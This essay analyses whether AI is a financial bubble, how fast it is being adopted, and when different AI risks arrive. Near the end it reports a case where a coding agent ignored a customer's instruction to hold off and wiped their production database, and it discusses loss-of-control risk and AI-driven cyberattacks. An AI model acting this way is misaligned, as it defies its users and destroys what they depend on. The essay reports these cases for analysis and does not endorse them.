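Others treat AI as the start of a sixth surge. The wealth manager HB Wealth (2026) describes the rush to build data centres, in places such as Ellendale, North Dakota, as typical of the early part of Perez's installation period, though Perez herself places overbuilding in the later part, the frenzy. The best argument for this view is that her definition of a technological revolution includes a new infrastructure, and AI is getting one. She also wrote about plastics in March 2024, before most of the money had been spent. Against this view, about three quarters of the cost of a new data centre is computing equipment, which comes directly from the 1971 surge.

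Stratechery argued around 2021 that the computing surge was already mature. If so, a successor is due, which is some indirect support for a sixth surge. Stratechery's candidate at the time was cryptocurrency, which shows how hard it is to identify a new surge while it is starting.

If AI is a sixth surge, the dates depend on when it began. In each of Perez's five surges, the first crash came 15 to 29 years after the start. Counting from 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, gives a crash between 2027 and 2041. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2037 to 2051. If a recession of two to thirteen years followed, deployment would begin between 2029 and 2064. A crash in 2026 or 2027 would be far earlier than the pattern predicts for a surge that began in 2022.

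The third view is that surges are the wrong unit of analysis. Warren and Gildea count individual technologies, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements compare AI with investment booms of any kind, including American shale oil and Japanese commercial property. Neither approach depends on which fifty-year wave AI belongs to.

| Placement | AI's position in late 2026 | What comes before broad deployment | When |
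|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the 1971 surge (Perez) | In a turning point that began in 2000 | Political reform | Possible now, but no date |
| Sixth surge (HB Wealth) | Installation period | A crash, then reform | About 2029 to 2064 |
| A single build-out (Warren and Gildea) | A boom that may go bust | Nothing in particular | No date |

The third view has the most evidence, because the tendency of build-outs to go bust is based on about 200 cases, while the dates of surges are based on five. It is also the least useful view for predicting timing.

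### How large the build-out is

The most direct figures for AI come from companies' reports to shareholders. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from filings with the US securities regulator.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
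| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 row mostly uses forecasts by the firms' managers, but none of the firms has given formal guidance for 2027. The shares are approximate because they divide worldwide spending by American output and include things like Amazon's warehouses. If we treat all of 2022's spending as ordinary business and subtract it, the 2026 share falls to about 1.9%. Including smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which spent about $38 billion in 2025, would raise it a little.

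*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, counts only what was built in the United States. It puts spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1% of GDP in mid-2025, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. The five firms' spending has roughly doubled since then, so that comparison is out of date.

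The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at between 1% and 1.5% of GDP, depending on what the estimate includes, so AI investment has clearly passed it. The railway comparison is less certain. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* gives 6.0% for railways at their peak, 1.2% for telecoms and 1.6% for AI in 2024. Tunguz credits the railway figure to a 1960 book by Melville Ulmer, but took it from an article by Silicon Valley Capital Partners. His AI figure assumes $500 billion of spending in 2024, more than twice what the five firms reported.

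Other comparisons mix peaks with averages. Columbia Business School reports an estimate by its professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that AI investment could average 2.8% of GDP, and describes this as larger than the railway boom at its peak. That figure is above the railways' average of about 2.5% over the 1870s and 1880s, but below their peak, which was nearly 5% by Ahamed's figures and nearly 6% by Justin Fox's. In July 2025 the investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), put spending on AI data centres at about a fifth of the railway peak. By 2026 it had reached roughly 40 to 50% of that peak, and on the 2027 estimate it would reach 57 to 70%.

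Kedrosky also pointed out that railway track lasts for decades but computer chips need frequent replacement, so the same share of GDP spent on data centres buys much less infrastructure that lasts.

### The turn to debt

Until recently, the AI boom didn't look much like the frenzy Perez describes, in which loose money flows to new firms while established ones hold back. Some of the world's largest and most profitable companies were paying for the AI build-out from their own earnings, and they had less debt than other firms.

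That has changed quickly. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) report in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that by the end of 2025 the five firms had issued more than $100 billion of bonds, over three times their average in the previous five years. Loans to AI companies from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to firms, rose from almost nothing to over $200 billion. Aldasoro and colleagues found that interest on these loans was 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, against 6.1 for loans to other companies. Lenders were treating AI firms as average risks while shareholders were paying for exceptional growth, so at least one group was probably wrong.

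Free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most of the big American cloud companies, according to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. Free cash flow is the money a firm has left from its operations after capital spending, so these companies can no longer pay for the build-out from what they earn, and it now depends on lenders. The *Review* also cites forecasts that capital spending by the biggest American technology firms could add up to $5.5 trillion by 2030.

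Much of the borrowing does not appear in the companies' accounts. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of such commitments at eight firms by mid-2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven firms, using a different method.

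Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how this works. Meta owns 20% of the venture that is building it, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. The venture raised about $27 billion of debt, and Meta will pay rent that covers the interest. The debt belongs to the venture, and American accounting rules do not count a lease as a liability until the asset goes into use. Meta can lease the data centre until 2049 but can leave every four years. If it leaves, the venture sells the data centre and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed price. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the project has only $1.12 available for every $1 of debt payments.

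Some of the demand is also circular. Chipmakers invest in AI developers and cloud companies, or help them borrow, and those customers then buy chips. The ECB warned that this makes it hard to tell how much customers would buy with their own money.

Slok (2026), in *AI and Financial Stability*, is more optimistic, though he works for Apollo, an investment firm with an interest in this kind of lending. He argues that a sudden rush to withdraw money is less likely now because pension funds and insurers, which can wait decades for their money, are paying for much of the build-out, whereas the dot-com boom relied on shares and short-term bank credit. This is a fair point about panics, but lenders could still lose money if the chips wear out or become obsolete before borrowers repay the debt. One of CoreWeave's loans, for example, runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind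 it.

The debt is also still small compared with the biggest firms' income. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle paid about $10 billion in interest in a year, while Google alone had about $64 billion in cash flow in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI debt just hit $350bn*. The weaker borrowers are companies such as CoreWeave, which got about two thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft.

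### November 2026

In the third week of November 2026, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost over $4 trillion in market value. Those companies included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had just held the largest public share offering ever. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, but its shares fell 23% that week.

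Croucher does not attribute the fall to bad news about AI. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, ten-year government bonds yielded nearly 5%, and Anthropic's listing tested how much investors would pay for an AI developer. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had also resigned as chief executive that month, and the board reinstated him the following Monday. Outside pressures such as interest rates helped end earlier booms.

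AI shares rallied at the end of November, but Schmedders argued on 3 December that the recovery had not reduced the risks in the debt. Companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, so the decline began well before the bad week. Lenders had also become more cautious. By late October the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of its roughly $28 billion of debt for Meta and Oracle data centres, and bond prices later fell.

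He worries most that apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers. When the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, for example, it also gave one to the ventures behind two data centres. Even if no large company defaulted, a cut in Meta's spending plans could lead investors to mark down its shares, its bonds and the ventures' debt together, and lenders might then refuse to finance new projects.

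### Whether revenue covers the cost

In past busts, companies had typically built capacity before they had customers to pay for it. Warren and Gildea estimate that the AI industry had not done so by the end of November 2026, because revenue from AI infrastructure was 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres then in service. This is the strongest evidence that AI differs from British railways in 1847 or American fibre in 2001.

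But the 143% covers only the data centres that already exist. To cover the cost of those that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. If that means breaking even at the end of the second year, the yearly cost would by then be almost four times what it is today (1.43 × 1.64² ≈ 3.8). Companies can still cancel orders for undelivered chips, which would reduce the cost but also the suppliers' revenue. The 143% is also less reassuring if some of the revenue comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money.

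The pessimists mostly look at the planned data centres. Schmedders reports that the research firm Gartner projects a $4.9 trillion gap through 2030 between AI revenue and what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. The economist Servaas Storm expects the bubble to pop because the cost of running AI models will rise faster than revenue. Gartner and Storm could both be right about 2030 even if Warren and Gildea are right about today.

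Wachter and Wachter infer the five firms' expectations from their planned spending. If the firms are investing sensibly, they must expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by a factor of about 2.7, because a smaller rise would not justify the spending planned through 2027. This is a useful measure of how much the firms are betting, but it is not evidence that they will succeed. In 1846, the same reasoning would have implied heavy traffic on British railways, and that traffic took decades to arrive.

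### Tests for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (May 2026) sets out the broadest approach to deciding whether AI is in a bubble. It has five parts: measure how exposed each firm is to AI, estimate what its future cash flows are worth, test its share price for the patterns that bubbles produce, compare publicity and share issues with earnings, and check whether the build-out can pay for itself. The last part uses a simple condition:

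yearly AI revenue ≥ (capital spending ÷ useful life) + running costs + (required return × capital invested)

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and investors want a return of 8%. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner needs 2 + 1 + 0.8 = $3.8 billion of revenue a year. If it lasts only three, the owner needs about $5.1 billion. Whether the project looks sound can therefore depend on how long the chips are expected to last.

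It concludes that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". Chip firms with large profits have solid support for much of their value. The bubble-like areas are privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. This is plausible, but it is a judgement based on other people's evidence, because the paper proposes the tests without running them. The paper also predates the November sell-off.

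Two other papers did run tests on share prices. Both start from the idea that in an ordinary market, the height of a price today says little about how fast it will rise tomorrow. In a bubble, people buy because the price has risen, so it rises faster the higher it gets. Researchers estimate

change in price = *a* + *b* × previous price

An estimate of *b* clearly above zero suggests a bubble. The estimate usually uses the logarithm of the price, and repeating it over many periods gives dates for the start and end of each episode.

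Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied a version of this test to twelve companies exposed to AI. Their version allows for long spells of unusually large price swings, which can otherwise look like bubbles. They found explosive growth in Nvidia's shares from January to August 2024 and in Tesla's from June 2020 to March 2021. In the current cycle, the signs were particularly strong for Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC. An episode can end without a crash. Nvidia's shares reached about $147 in November 2024, three months after its episode ended.

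Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that the standard test for bubbles is badly suited to new technologies. When firms adopt a technology at an accelerating rate, investors can reasonably expect accelerating profits, and share prices then rise explosively without any speculation. In simulated markets with no bubble, the test reported one in 93% of cases, compared with an intended false-positive rate of 5%.

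To correct for this, they estimate how much of the price technology can explain, using productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and test only the remainder for a bubble. The adjusted test still detects a bubble in the Nasdaq from December 1999 to March 2000. It detects none in the AI rally of 2020–25, although Tesla and Apple show some signs individually.

A bubble also raises investment and patents, so the adjustment can remove part of the bubble along with the technology. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result limits how large a remaining bubble could be but does not prove there is none. The problem is especially serious for AI because the possible excess is in the investment itself. Their data also end before cash flow turned negative in 2026. Together, the two papers make it less likely that there was a market-wide mania like that of early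 2000 in the period up to 2025, but neither tests whether the debt is sound.

### What would show that a turning point had come

A fall in share prices is not enough to show that a technology's mania is over. The Dow Jones average fell by almost 23% on 19 October 1987, 16 years into the computing surge but before the internet mania. Prices can recover and then fall much further. The Nasdaq rose by about a third between late May and early September 2000, then lost most of its value over the next two years. The 10% fall of November 2026 is also much smaller than the median fall of 58% in past busts.

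Spending on the build-out would be better evidence. A bust would require the big cloud companies to cut their plans, cancel chip orders and leave data centres unfinished. Spending can keep rising after share prices peak, as it did in Britain, where railway spending peaked two years after railway shares. If AI shares peaked in June 2026, the same delay would mean spending could keep rising until 2028. Cuts would probably also slow economic growth. After past investment booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, and the largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom.

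Credit is the other thing to watch, particularly the extra interest lenders demand from the big cloud companies and whether weaker borrowers can refinance loans as they fall due. The extra interest had risen by November 2026, but Schmedders still described a credit crisis as a possibility in early December.

Even a severe bust in shares, spending and credit would not complete a turning point in Perez's sense, which also requires reforms that bring finance under control and spread the gains more widely. If AI is a sixth surge, the bust would begin its turning point. If Perez is right that AI belongs to the computing surge, the bust would be the third crash in a turning point that has already lasted 26 years. Changes in government policy and wages would then be better evidence than the stock market that the turning point was ending.

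## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

Access to AI is spreading faster than access to earlier technologies did, and the number of users has also grown very quickly. The depth of use looks much more ordinary so far, except perhaps in software. Access and use spread at different speeds, and both affect when harm peaks. Share prices and bond yields reflect what investors expect from AI, so they don't measure how many people use it.

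### The historical baseline

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2008) estimated the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Their paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covers 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 and 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, cars, telephones, PCs and MRI scanners.

Reliable adoption dates are scarce, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from how use grew. Use of a new technology typically rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so a flatter curve suggests an earlier start. They estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor merchant ships in 1813, which was 25 years after its first steamboat patent. Their estimates were 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

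The average lag across all technologies was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half of the countries, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

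The data may exaggerate the trend. They end in 2003, so the average delay for railways can include countries that waited 120 years, but the average for the internet leaves out countries that adopted it after 2003. Comin and Hobijn also discarded nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. Still, these problems probably can't explain a fall in the average delay from about a century to under 15 years.

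Extending the trend to AI does not give a useful forecast. Singapore and Hong Kong adopted the internet about seven years after its invention. If lags kept shrinking by 4.3 years per decade, a technology invented about 16 years after the internet would have reached them with no lag. Comin and Hobijn's work gives good reason to expect AI to reach most countries quickly, but no way to estimate how many years that will take.

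A technology can also reach a country long before most people there use it much. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) estimated separately when technologies arrived in each country and how much they were used. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how much they used them. The later text, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries.

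In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when diffusion is measured by the amount of use. The simplest model of when total harm peaks assumes a logistic curve, on which use levels off. The number of people with a telephone stops growing when everyone has one, but the time they spend talking may keep rising. Harm that depends on time spent can therefore peak much later than the number of users would imply.

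### Wide use and deep use

More than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet did not reach a billion users until about 2005, roughly 14 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public. AI spread faster partly because most of its users already had a computer and a connection, while early internet users had to buy both. But the reason for the speed doesn't matter for harms that require only an ordinary user with a phone.

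AI use at work looks much less advanced when survey questions are stricter. The polling company Gallup published its third-quarter 2026 figures in November. Fortune reported the Census Bureau's figures for American businesses in December, and the consulting firm McKinsey published its survey of companies in August.

| Measure | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
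| American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| American businesses that use AI | About 25% | Census Bureau |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |

The last two rows are not comparable because the surveys cover different groups of firms. The Census Bureau counts American businesses of every size, most of which are small. AI use also varies greatly between industries and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

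McKinsey's figure had not risen since its previous survey, although more people were using AI at work. That is some evidence that most of this use is shallow. But even deep use may not raise profits, because if every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

A rough calculation shows that more than half of a firm's staff can use AI while few of the firm's working hours involve it. In a firm of 100 people that matched Gallup's figures, 16 would use AI daily and another 37 less often. If, for illustration, the daily users spent one hour in eight with it and the others one hour a month, only about 2% of the firm's working hours would involve AI.

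Earlier survey data gave a similar result. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that people got about a quarter more done in the hours when they used it.

Working hours are becoming a worse measure, though, because an AI agent can work for hours without anyone watching. Customer spending captures some of this work. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 when Todd wrote. If new users had driven all of this growth, the companies would soon have run out of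 people, so existing customers must be spending much more. Some of those customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, which makes revenue a less reliable sign of lasting use.

AI use seems deepest in software. By early 2026, researchers trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers were struggling to find enough who were willing to do some of the work without it.

### Why deep use takes longer

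In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory may improve a model within months, but a reliable product often takes much longer to develop because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and data collection, but this has taken more than twenty years because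 companies cannot let unsafe cars learn by crashing on public roads.

Adopters then run into problems the developer did not anticipate. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

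Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most rely on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. None use modern AI methods, partly because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each one has to work out for itself how to use AI. An employee can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but the employer gets the larger gain only after it has changed who does what, retrained people and decided who is responsible for mistakes. Deep use can therefore come decades after wide use. Factory owners in David's study of electric motors faced a similar problem, and they took about forty years to get the full benefit.

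Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. They accept that 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs took three years to reach 20%. But PCs cost far more than generative AI, and their early owners may have spent many more hours using them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, rejects the comparison with PCs and proposes smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. These are better comparisons for how people get access to AI, because they also spread over existing networks. Railways needed track and electric motors needed rebuilt factories, but an AI developer can put a new model on a billion phones overnight. Smartphones, search engines and social media are worse comparisons for how hospitals and banks adopt AI, because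 installing the software is the easiest part of the process.

Another objection in the reply is that surveys of adults miss companies whose software calls an AI model directly. This is a fair criticism, so the figure for working hours is probably too low. The broader objection is that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave, not how powerful the technology is. That is true, but when AI causes harm at work depends on both.

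### Access to the same capability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a product can reach everyone on the day of its release, but they deny that people will change their habits as quickly. For harms that need only one determined person, access matters more than habits. The best measure of access is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take it back or watch how people use it.

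The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, based on a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a similar gap in December using a different index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists estimates for particular skills.

| Date of estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models trail |
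|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability (Raschka) | 3 months for the best model, 6 for the best American one |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached its score. The gap changes from week to week. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. At release, other flagship models were between 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days behind (Amazon Ergo, on 1 December 2026).

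These figures probably understate the true lag. Raschka notes that AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Developers can also train a model on questions that resemble a public test, and on private tests the gap has been nearly twice as long. Even so, a lag of six months or a year is far shorter than the decades countries took to adopt railways or the telephone.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models' lag behind closed models is longer than average but still short. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, first among open-weight models. Later in October, Epoch AI published a test in which the same model used fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but users had not yet received, to build working attacks on the browser. Each attack needed one click from the victim and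 cost roughly $1,000 to make.

The price of using a given AI capability is also falling quickly. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a particular test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Once a small model matches an earlier capability, people can use that capability without an account with an AI company or much money.

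In their paper on compute efficiency, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that cheaper computing widens access but also lets the leaders pull ahead. The table shows both effects using an invented rate, with the cost of training a model of a given ability falling by two thirds each year.

| Years after the first model | Cost of matching the first model | Effective computing power from $1 billion (first year = 1) |
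|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 2 | $111 million | 9 |
| 4 | $12 million | 81 |
| 6 | $1.4 million | 729 |
| 10 | $17,000 | 59,049 |

At this rate, a private individual would have to wait about ten years to train a copy of the first model. But access spreads in months because companies such as Z.ai pay for the training and release the models for free. At least for individuals, access therefore depends more on whether a few companies are willing to keep doing this than on the falling cost of training.

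The AI developers that spend the most on computing power usually see a dangerous capability first, so they have some time to warn governments and help fix weaknesses before others catch up. But a lag of four to seven months gives a hospital or a water company little time to update its systems.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI was more likely to take over AI research gradually than suddenly. They thought this didn't matter much because they expected both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. If AI makes AI research much faster, each new capability will arrive sooner, and so will the open-weight copy that follows a few months later.

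The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks, its team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work.

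METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined score, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

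METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

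Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like. The tasks also have clear right answers, unlike many jobs. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

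In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling in about a year is faster than "gradual" suggests, though it is not a sudden break. It is strong evidence about invention, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor already expected to move fastest, but much weaker evidence about how soon a hospital can rely on the result.

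Faster progress also widens the capability gap between leading and open-weight models if the lag in months stays the same. If the whole industry moves 1.4 times as fast and open-weight models stay four months behind, the gap equals about five and a half months of progress at the old pace. But other people still get each capability four months after the leaders do.

### Which view each measurement supports

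Most of the disagreement about speed comes from measuring different things.

| Measurement | View it supports | How much weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI users | Fast spread | A lot, for harms that need only casual use |
| Employees who use AI at all | Fast spread | Some, since a few uses a year count |
| Employees who use AI daily | Slow spread | Some, though the share is high for a four-year-old product |
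| Businesses that use AI | Slow spread | Some, though small firms dominate the count |
| Companies reporting an effect on profit | Slow spread | Some, because competition can hide the gains |
| Revenue of AI developers | Fast spread | Some, until customers pay from their own earnings |
| Open-weight lag and falling prices | Fast spread | A lot for access, little for deep use |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | Fast invention | A lot for invention, little for adoption |

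Better models could still speed up adoption by doing some of the adapting themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that products such as social media feeds need a huge amount of handwritten code around the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which wrote about 90% of its own code. If an agent can connect itself to a firm's old systems and learn how the firm works, the firm could need fewer years to reorganise. This is easiest in programming, where code can usually be tested within seconds and mistakes undone. A hospital cannot test a new way of treating sepsis that quickly, however good the model is.

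How AI compares with earlier booms also depends on how its use is measured. More than half of American employees already use AI at work at least occasionally, and the build-out has not yet ended in a bust. By that measure, AI resembles the internet, which half of American adults were using by the year of the dot-com crash. But only 16% of employees use AI daily, so a crash could easily come before daily use reaches half, as it did for British railways before their halfway point.

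## Which AI risks wait for broad deployment, and which do not?

Some AI risks depend on broad deployment, but others could arise sooner, even if broad deployment is decades away. A hospital that has never bought an AI product can't suffer from that product's mistakes, but criminals can still use AI to break into its computers. An AI system being tested in a laboratory may also do damage before it has any customers.

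Three timelines matter here. The financial timeline covers boom, crash and recovery. The adoption timeline covers how quickly people and firms take up AI and hand over more of their work to it. The capability timeline covers how quickly the best models improve and how quickly other people gain access to their capabilities.

### What each risk grows with

Accident risk in everyday use grows with adoption. If twice as many clinics let an AI agent handle their prescriptions, roughly twice as many patients are exposed to its mistakes, unless the agent errs less often or the clinics catch more of its errors. The risk depends as much on what people entrust to AI as on how many use it, because a wrong dose can kill a patient, while a wrong restaurant opening time only spoils an evening.

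Misuse risk depends on how many people who want to do harm can get a capable enough model, and when. The number of ordinary users hardly matters, and the victims need not use AI at all. The timing of the risk therefore follows advances in model capability, with a delay of some months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

Adoption still has a secondary effect on misuse, because AI systems inside an organisation give attackers more to attack. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, made this point in an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027. It also forecast that AI tools would give more states and criminals the ability to break into networks.

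Loss-of-control risk grows with the capability of frontier models and the freedom their developers give them. A developer may use a model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, before selling it.

| Risk | Grows with | Who must be using AI | Clock that sets the timing | Can it be severe before broad deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in everyday use | Adoption | The victim, or an organisation the victim relies on | Adoption | Only where use is already wide |
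| Misuse | Access | The attacker | Capability, plus the delay before others have it | Yes |
| Loss of control | Capability of frontier models | The developer | Capability | Yes, even before release |

The financial clock can affect the dates of the three only indirectly. Financing pays for training new models and for the products that firms adopt, so it can speed up or slow down the other two clocks.

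Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, their November report for the World Internet Conference. Greater capability lowers the barriers to harmful activities, while deeper adoption brings failures into organisations' daily operations.

### Accidents so far

Chatbots already have more than a billion users, so accidents in private use have not depended on firms reorganising. On 14 October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces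 more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built strong protections for young users.

The states still have to prove these allegations, and some of the conduct they describe, such as helping a user to plan violence, would count as misuse. But with so many users, it is plausible that serious accidents are already numerous. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a million each year, a billion users would mean 1,000 victims a year. Similarly, yearly deaths from American cars peaked in 1972, even though each mile driven was far safer than it had been fifty years earlier.

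AI agents have had fewer chances to fail at work because few firms have given them much to do yet. Qiao and colleagues describe a case from July 2025 in which a customer of a software-writing platform told its agent to hold off on changing the code, but the agent wiped the database the customer's business ran on. The platform quickly added safeguards, including separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers depend on.

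That fix protects every customer of the platform from the same mistake, as interlocked signals protected every train on a line. But new kinds of work bring new mistakes. The NCSC warned in August 2026 that AI agents can do things nobody intended or approved and that the risk rises with their autonomy, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). It urged organisations to limit what agents can reach and to keep the ability to switch them off. Only 16% of American employees use AI daily, so most accidents of this kind are probably still to come.

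### Misuse in the autumn of 2026

Attacks by people using AI agents rose sharply within a few months. ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security teams to test their own defences, came out in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks with tools of this type. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to free tools, which attackers combined with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

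On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. That week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI named no victims and gave no count.

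ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. It also gives the clearest evidence that nobody can withdraw access once it has spread. The tool ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, where it was hosted, on 8 October. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 control panels for it, and about 90% first appeared after the takedown. Some panels belonged to researchers and security teams, so the total is not a count of attackers.

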